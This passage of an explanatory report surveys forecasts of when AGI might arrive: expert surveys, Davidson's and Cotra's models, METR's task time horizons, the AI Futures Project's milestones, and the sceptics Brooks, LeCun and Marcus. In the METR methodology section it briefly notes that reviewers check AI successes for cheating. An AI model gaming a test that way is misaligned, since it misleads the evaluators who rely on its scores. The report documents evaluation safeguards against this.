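The simple charge of hype fits company leaders' recent behaviour less well. Signatories of the July statement asked the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development. Industry leaders including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later called for a more moderate pace, as *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reported in October. A company that only wanted to attract investment would be unlikely to ask for this. A cynic could answer that warning about a product also advertises its power, and that established companies may cope better with new rules than their rivals.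 But more than half of the AI researchers in a survey also favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, as *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November.

Inside knowledge is most useful for short-term forecasts. A chief scientist may have a good idea of what next year's model will do, but nobody has inside information about 2035. Insiders' predictions about automating their own research therefore deserve more weight than their predictions of when AI will be able to do every desk job.

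### Why the answers differ

The table lists the forecasts in the order in which people made them.

| Source | What they forecast | Date asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
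| Google DeepMind | AI matches the top 1% of skilled adults at many non-physical tasks | April 2025 | "Plausible" by 2030 |
| Barnett, on Metaculus | The first AGI comes from deep learning | Figure from November 2025 | 95%, no date |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agrees that AI on sale beats 90th-percentile professionals in every desk job, at up to five times human cost | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
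| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | AI research becomes automated | July 2026 | Companies believe they "could be close" |
| Sacher and colleagues, Anthropic staff | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | August 2026 | 91% of people expect it by 2030 |
| Sacher and colleagues, US adults | The same | August 2026 | 39% of people expect it by 2030 |

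The wording of the question affects the forecast dates more than any other measurable factor. Within one survey of one population, different wordings produced dates of 2047 and 2116. No two organisations in the table used the same definition, so their dates would differ even if all the groups held the same beliefs about the technology.

Survey results also depend heavily on who takes part. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reported on a survey that was open to volunteers from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and they were roughly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. The researchers whom AI Impacts had approached just over a year earlier gave 2047 for a milestone with the same name. New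 evidence may explain some of the 17-year gap, but people who volunteer for a survey about whether AGI is coming soon are unlikely to be typical.

The same problem affected the survey by Müller and Bostrom described earlier. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the survey's 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The conference group also had the highest response rate. Most AI researchers at the time worked on narrower problems, and people who choose to spend their careers on general intelligence are likely to think it achievable.

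Anthropic's staff also differ from the public in this way, and they have a financial interest in rapid progress. No survey has measured how much that interest affects their answers. It may affect them less than outsiders suspect. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours forecast, judged in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

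Forecasts also go out of date quickly. The AI Impacts date moved by 13 years in just over a year. The Forecasting Research Institute found a smaller shift among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both its first survey, in mid-2025, and its spring 2026 survey. It asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than a point.

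The panel gave its AGI dates seven months ago. While the survey was still open, a new model nearly reached the level on software tasks that the median expert expected for the end of the year. If the institute repeated the survey now, the dates would probably be somewhat earlier than 2050 and 2047.

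## What do forecasts built on measured trends say?

Some forecasters calculate a date for AGI from something they can count or measure, such as years of failed attempts to build it, the computing power of the brain or the length of task that AI can complete. Readers can check each step and put in their own assumptions, whereas surveys seldom record how people reached their answers. The calculations still depend on judgment, because forecasters have to decide what level of the measured quantity would amount to AGI and whether the trend will last that long.

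### Counting the years without AGI

Davidson imagined a person who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and knows only how much effort has gone into it and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson then asked how likely this person should think it is that someone will build AGI in the coming year.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting each year as a trial, the 64 failures from 1957 to 2020 give a chance of 1 in 66 for 2021, and 20% for 2021 through 2036. But the rule also implies that AI's founders should have given themselves a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

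Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance, *p*. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is

1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

With *p* = 1/300 and 64 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1/364. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 pass without AGI is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 4%. The 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so someone who expected AGI to be very hard in 1956 learns little from them.

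The result depends mostly on *p*, which Davidson chose by analogy. Scientific fields have often reached very ambitious goals within decades. Nobody had managed sustained powered flight before 1900, and by 1969 people had landed on the Moon. He therefore gave AGI at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which means a *p* of 1/1000 or more. But technologies that transform all of work and society are very rare. He counted two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and concluded that *p* should be no more than 1/100. His choice of 1/300 lies between these limits, which give AGI a 1.5% and a 9% chance of arriving by 2036.

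Davidson's central estimate was 8%, twice the result above, because he thought calendar years were a poor measure of effort. Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, but he preferred an estimate of 11% for AI research. If every 4% of growth counts as one trial, AI research has nearly three trials a year, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 8%. He also tried counting every 20% increase in the computation used for the largest AI systems as a trial, which gave 15%. He gave the versions based on calendar years, research growth and computation a weight of 30% each, and gave 10% to AGI being impossible. The weighted average is 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 8%, although his full calculation also adjusted the weights for the probability of AGI by 2020 under each version.

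Davidson assumed that spending on computation for the largest system would reach $1 billion by 2036, but according to 80,000 Hours, companies are already building data centres big enough for training runs that would cost about $10 billion. Correcting this assumption would raise his estimate, though six more years without AGI lower it a little. With *p* = 1/300 and calendar years as trials, the rule now gives about 1% for 2027 to 2030.

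Davidson also tested a version of his model in which researchers must complete several steps, since research may not have the same chance of success every year. After a few decades, this version's yearly chance was within a factor of two of the original's. But this holds only for a forecaster who has no idea how many steps remain. People in 2026 have seen what AI can do, so Davidson's 8% is best treated as a starting point to adjust using that evidence. Davidson has changed his own view a lot. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and was improving faster.

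### Comparing computers with brains

Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Davidson's, brought in more evidence from AI in a 2020 draft report. She tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when someone could afford it. She used the human brain as a reference point because it is the only known example of general intelligence.

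The calculation starts with the brain's computing speed. Estimates vary enormously, but a common central figure is the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a person's brain does around 10<sup>24</sup> operations while growing up and learning an adult's skills, a total called the "lifetime anchor". The "evolution anchor" is the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors, which Cotra put at about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. She gave most weight to estimates between the two. For these, she assumed the AI would need about as much computation per second as a brain, and used trends in deep learning to estimate how much training a network of that size would require.

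She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would grow. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it up to about 2040, partly because she now required only AI that could automate research and development, and partly because she thought it more likely than before that training on short tasks would be enough.

The main objection, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made at length in 2021, is that the amount of computation the brain does has no known relationship to the amount a machine with a different design would need. That amount depends on the machine's algorithm, which nobody knows. An engineer who knew exactly how much energy a pigeon uses would still not know how big an engine an aeroplane needs.

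Cotra's anchors span 17 powers of ten, from the lifetime figure to the evolution figure, which shows how serious this problem is. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the choice between those two could move a forecast by 28 years, while a tenfold error would move it by less than two. Davidson, who used both anchors in his own work on computation, thought that the lifetime figure was probably too low and the evolution figure too high. The largest models have already passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations without becoming AGI, which counts against the lowest anchor but isn't evidence for or against the others.

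### Timing the tasks that AI can do

Neither method measures how capable AI is. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) of the non-profit evaluator METR proposed an easily understood measure, the 50% time horizon. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

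METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluators measure a time horizon. They first pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate if there are no reliable times. An AI system then makes six separate attempts at each task. Software scores the attempts, and human reviewers check any success that might have come from cheating. Finally, the evaluators fit an S-shaped curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%.

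A model with a two-hour horizon may complete some two-hour tasks every time and others never, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, reaching about an hour in March 2025. Growth then sped up so much that METR began to run out of hard tasks. METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she thought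 this was much too low.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer tasks in November. They found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A month of work is about 167 hours, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. That is 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings, which would take nine to ten months at the current pace, or about 18 months if the doubling time returned to seven months. However, a model that succeeds only half the time would be a poor replacement for an employee. The table also starts from the three-hour horizon at 80% reliability that 80,000 Hours gave in October, before METR published its results on the longer tasks.

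| Chance of completing a 167-hour task | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 80% | About 3 hours | 5.8 | August 2028 | Spring 2030 |

Errors in the human times affect these dates less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that a plausible systematic error in those times would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

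Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor may also not always be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, but that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had already passed the 30-minute mark by March 2025, and their horizons have grown faster since, so this finding does not seem to be a reason to discount the trend.

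The future shape of the curve is harder to predict. METR found that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a particular date. METR did not try a curve that levels off, because there was no sign of a slowdown from which to estimate the ceiling, though a ceiling is still possible. Growth could also become faster than exponential. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no longest task, so its time horizon would be infinite. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point outgrow any exponential.

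### What a one-month horizon leaves out

A model with a one-month horizon might not be able to do an employee's work for a month. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. The people who do them start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who has spent years with the same colleagues and software would often do equivalent work much faster. Real jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that can't be scored automatically. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

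The November evaluation included some tasks that required judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have sped up in other areas.

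Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He calculated that, at 80% reliability, the time horizons predicted from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those seen in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible for anybody, and Naam used horizons predicted from a general index of capability instead of METR's own measurements. But these problems would have to explain a very large gap.

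If the gap stayed at 33-fold, AI would need about five more doublings to do in real work what it can do in tests. That would take 18 months at the current pace, or about three years if the doubling time were seven months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, but if he is right, dates for real work based on the METR curve are far too early.

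### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project asks when AI will be able to take over AI research, which would speed up everything that follows. Its model has three main milestones:

- An "automated coder" is good enough that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- The "superhuman AI researcher", defined earlier, meets the same standard for AI research.
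- A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to most definitions of AGI.

The forecasters first used METR's time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also found that people disagree strongly about how fast the horizon will grow, which can lead to vastly different dates. They therefore added two more inputs, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

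Their favourite trend to forecast from is how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Going from a 2-fold to a 20-fold speed-up raises the gain from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This simple extrapolation puts the automated coder in May 2028.

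The starting speed-up is very uncertain. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times. With the other assumptions unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives a forecast of spring 2029, while starting from 4 gives September 2027.

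Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue all led to similar dates. The match is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, since the same people chose the threshold for each. Revenue depends on how quickly customers adopt existing AI as well as on what it can do.

The forecasters revised their dates three times in 2026. The table gives the median dates of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

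| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Longer time horizons, growing faster |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speed-up and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic |

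Part of the April change came from data. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited METR's revised measurements and the results of new models as reasons for assuming faster growth. But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the milestone forward by six months.

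The November change was larger than it looks in the table, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. In August, Lifland had forecast an automated coder for 2030, with a 10% chance that it would not arrive before October 2070. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

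### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The forecasters said their biggest single reason for the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

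Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

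The model gives this observation less than a 4% chance, so the model may be wrong, but the observation is also far from certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate as a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies reduces the estimate to 1.4. That estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, in which case some of the acceleration never happened. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the lower estimate means that AI is speeding up progress by about 1.3 times, rather than the 1.7 times implied by the main estimate.

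"Twice as fast" also assumes that each point on the benchmark index represents the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does. If points near the top of the index are easier to gain than those lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Still, METR's staff saw it and broadly believe the result, which makes the result much stronger than a company's own claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

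One of the simpler methods extrapolates recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to work on, and predicts a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027, about ten months after the update. If that forecast assumes twice the historical pace, a rough calculation suggests the same progress would take about 14 months at 1.4 times the historical pace and 18 months at 1.1 times. The milestone would slip only to the first half of 2028.

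So the date depends even more on how good AI's research taste is today, which nobody has measured directly. In a typical simulated future that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI already had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. If the true speed-up is smaller, that inference is weaker and AI's taste has further to improve. METR's evaluation-design task is one of the few direct tests of this sort of skill. Ten days after the AI Futures Project's update, METR reported that its staff found none of the models' designs useful. This is only one task, but the result is hard to reconcile with AI choosing research projects as well as an average professional.

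Without METR's assessment, the evidence still points to rapid progress, but less dramatically. Extrapolating from the coding and research speed-ups that staff report gives a date of mid-2028, but staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given even odds of one before 2029. The assessment therefore moved his forecast by about a year and the others' forecasts by more.

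### Limits around 2030

All these extrapolations depend on continued growth in the inputs to AI research. 80,000 Hours thinks this growth can continue until at least 2028, but not at current rates much beyond 2030.

Money shows why. Anthropic's Dario Amodei projected that a training run of the size possible by about 2028 would cost around $10 billion. Suppose training compute goes on growing fourfold a year, while each dollar buys a third more computing every year, roughly the improvement that Davidson assumed. Spending on the largest run would then have to triple each year:

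| Year | Cost of the largest training run |
|---|---|
| 2028 | $10 billion |
| 2029 | $30 billion |
| 2030 | $90 billion |
| 2031 | $270 billion |
| 2032 | $810 billion |

Companies such as Google and Microsoft earn $50 billion to $100 billion in profit a year, so by 2030 one training run would cost about a year's profit. AI companies' revenue already exceeds $100 billion a year and is growing quickly, which could postpone the problem, but revenue can't triple every year for long either. Supplies of chips and power have similar limits, because chip factories and power stations take years to build and other industries also need their output. The number of capable AI researchers can't keep growing at its recent rate either.

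One source of rapid growth, the expansion of reinforcement learning, may already be fading. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that it now uses most of training compute, so it can grow only as fast as the total. This is a good reason to doubt that time horizons will keep doubling every 3.6 months, unless developers find another new method or research done by AI makes up for the slowdown.

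Whether AI can make up the difference depends on how much research needs computing power as well as ideas. A company with a million automated researchers might have far too few chips to test their ideas. Davidson argues that, if METR is right, the speed-up at Anthropic disproves the strongest version of this objection, because extra labour has already about doubled the pace of progress. He still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power will hold research back later, and that some better algorithms will work only at scales nobody can yet afford.

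Limits on money and chips in 2030 will come too late to prevent a superhuman AI researcher if one arrives in 2027, but they matter a great deal if the early forecasts are wrong by even a few years. Closing a 33-fold gap between tests and real work takes 18 months if time horizons double every 3.6 months, but five years if they double every year.

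## Why do sceptics expect AGI later, or not from deep learning?

If the trends in time horizons and coding speed continue, AI could take over AI research by 2027 or 2028. Many researchers think this is far too early, but their objections differ. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that it will happen so soon. Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that the current method will work, so either could accept an early date for AI built in some other way. The linguist Emily Bender questions the concept itself, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term doesn't name a coherent set of technologies that exists or soon will, though people use it as if it did.

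Bender's objection is about what a word refers to, so no achievement by an AI system could refute it. It is a fair criticism of forecasts that leave AGI undefined, but a forecaster can avoid it by naming a specific milestone, as the AI Futures Project does with its superhuman AI researcher. The doubts about date and method are empirical, and results from 2026 bear on most of them.

### What might deep learning lack?

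LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models lack a model of the physical world, a lasting memory and the ability to plan. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text, and that much of what the child has learned isn't written down anywhere. He wants to train networks on video to predict in outline what will happen next, ignoring unpredictable details. Such a system could plan by working out the likely results of its actions.

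In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations, so text evidently contains more information about the physical world than he had thought.

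Models have become much better at everyday reasoning in words since then. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and puzzles about space, time and social situations, was meant to show that ordinary people still beat every model. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable came close with 81.9%. The test's creators have since struck out their claim that people outperform every model.

The models have more trouble with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, which suggests that the models often misread the picture to begin with.

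Robots are even further behind. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that no laboratory had shown a home robot that could cope with clutter and a single step. No robot had done anything like carrying a parcel up an unfamiliar staircase and putting it in a bin with an unfamiliar handle, which a nine-year-old can do. Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and not humanoids, but he has also been building humanoids since 1992.

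LeCun was wrong about what models can learn from text, but he may still be right about physical skills. Clumsy robots could delay AGI for decades under Irpan's definition, but they don't matter under the Forecasting Research Institute's, which leaves out physical work.

Deep learning's need for many examples is a separate problem. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) uses game-playing programs to argue that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, played about 196 million games in training. At two hours a game, a person would need almost 45,000 years of non-stop play to match that. AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, had the equivalent of 200 years of practice. Yet it could at first play only one of the game's three factions and could not adapt to unfamiliar maps, which even poor human players do easily.

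Language models have weakened the point about adapting, because they can often do an unfamiliar task from a few lines of instructions, without further training. But they still need a huge amount of training to begin with, and they don't retain what they learn in use, which is also one of Sutton's criticisms. The amount of training may be only an expense for a company, since it can train a model once and run millions of copies. It is a serious obstacle where experience is scarce, because a model could not get 45,000 years of practice at running a hospital, for example, without a very good simulation of one.

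Marcus has made similar criticisms since 2018, and thinks neural networks should be combined with symbolic methods, which work by explicit rules. He published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. That May he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not be able to do at least three of these five things in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
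- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

AI has made the most progress on the last of these. Kelly and colleagues mention a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Marcus set a wider test by asking for any proof in the literature, but it no longer looks safe to bet that AI will fail it. Betting against AI on cooking still looks safe. The other three depend on how strictly one reads "accurately", "reliably" and "bug-free", since models can already do much of each task.

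Deep learning did not stall where Marcus expected it to. However, he can fairly say that the mathematical results owe something to the approach he recommends, because they came from pairing a neural network with a proof checker that follows explicit rules. Progress since 2022 is better evidence against the claim that deep learning has stalled than against the claim that it needs other methods.

Many researchers share that second view. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in which 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is compatible with the Metaculus forecast that the first AGI will almost certainly come from deep learning, since the missing ideas could be improvements to deep learning.

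The survey is also hard to judge against later events. Its question gave no date, and developers had only recently begun to rely on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Someone who counts that method as a new idea could say that the 76% were right and that AI has progressed quickly anyway.

Brooks also argues that replacing deep learning would take a long time, because today's artificial neurons are based on a design that researchers had settled on by 1960. The cost of training gives companies a strong incentive to find something better, and Brooks expects several candidates but no clear winner by 2036. If he is right and deep learning in its present form can't produce AGI, then AGI is more than ten years away.

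### Ten steps to 0.4%

A forecaster can think every obstacle to AGI can be overcome and still give it a very low probability if there are enough obstacles. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten events that would all have to happen by then and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Both thought AGI was likely in the long run, and Sanders worked at OpenAI.

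| What must happen by 2043 | Chance, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
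| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps easily produces a small number, even when each step is more likely than not to succeed. For example, ten steps with a 60% chance each give 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%.

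That result assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Suppose instead that AGI is either easy or hard, with even odds, and that each step has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. At the start, each step still has a 60% chance. But the chance that all ten succeed is half of 0.9<sup>10</sup> plus half of 0.3<sup>10</sup>, which is 17%, nearly 30 times as high. Each success is evidence that AGI is easy, so the chance for the next step should rise from 60% to 75% after one success and 84% after two.

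Alternative routes also raise the chance of success. If every step has a second, independent way to succeed, also with a 60% chance, the chance for each step rises to 84% and the chance for all ten is again 17%. A complete second path with ten steps of its own raises the total only from 0.6% to 1.2%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They described the steps broadly enough to cover many technical routes, and they adjusted the probability of each step to reflect the success of earlier ones. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than we do today. But it is difficult to imagine a world where five improbable things have already happened and judge the sixth without being influenced by the real world.

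The lowest figure in the table, 16% for cost, is the most doubtful. It is based on an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, at least 100,000 times the central figure behind Cotra's brain-based forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve no more than a hundredfold in 15 years. Using the figure behind Cotra's forecast would remove most of that gap. They did allow for a large error, giving an 80% chance that AGI needs between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times the brain's computation.

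Even so, correcting this step wouldn't make AGI likely by their definition. If the cost step had an 80% chance instead of 16%, the overall probability would be 2%. If the first three steps were certain, the other seven would still limit it to about 10%. Those seven include robots, factories and peace because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were forecasting machines that already do nearly all valuable work, cheaply and on a large scale. The AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 without contradicting their forecast.

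But it would change the later probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AI to help with robots but doubted it would speed up chip-making much. If AI is already accelerating research, as METR believes, several of the technical steps may become more likely together. The risk of a slowdown might also grow. They thought regulation would become much more likely as AGI approached, and the statement that AI company employees signed in July 2026 fits that expectation. Their calculation includes pandemics only as something that could stop AGI.

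### From the laboratory to the economy

Brooks gives the latest date in this debate. McKinsey's primer quotes him as saying 2300, though he said 2200 in Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews. Nobody can forecast AGI to the nearest century, so both figures are best understood as "not for a very long time". His predictions about specific abilities are more informative. He doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog until at least 2048, or one that understands people as well as a six-year-old does until at least 2050.

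His reasoning comes from the history of technology. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates four processes that he thinks people confuse:

- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration.
- Hype can grow from nothing in months.
- Wide adoption takes 20 years or more, even for software, which costs nothing to copy.
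- Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment on a large scale.

After a laboratory success there is often a "gold rush", with a major improvement every six months or so. Brooks thinks people see that speed and expect the whole process to go as fast. He first heard a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich, and first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By 2026 Waymo's cars still made mistakes (one had just dropped him off in the wrong place), and the company had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

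Brooks has checked his forecasts more publicly than most forecasters. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about cars, AI and space travel with dates attached, and he has reviewed them every year since. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up pretty well, but that he had been a little too optimistic. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven more early, leaving 19 open.

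His record is good, but it overstates how well he forecasts. He mostly predicts that something will happen no earlier than a certain year, and being too pessimistic can't make him wrong on those predictions. If he predicts that a product won't arrive before 2028 and it arrives in 2060, he is right.

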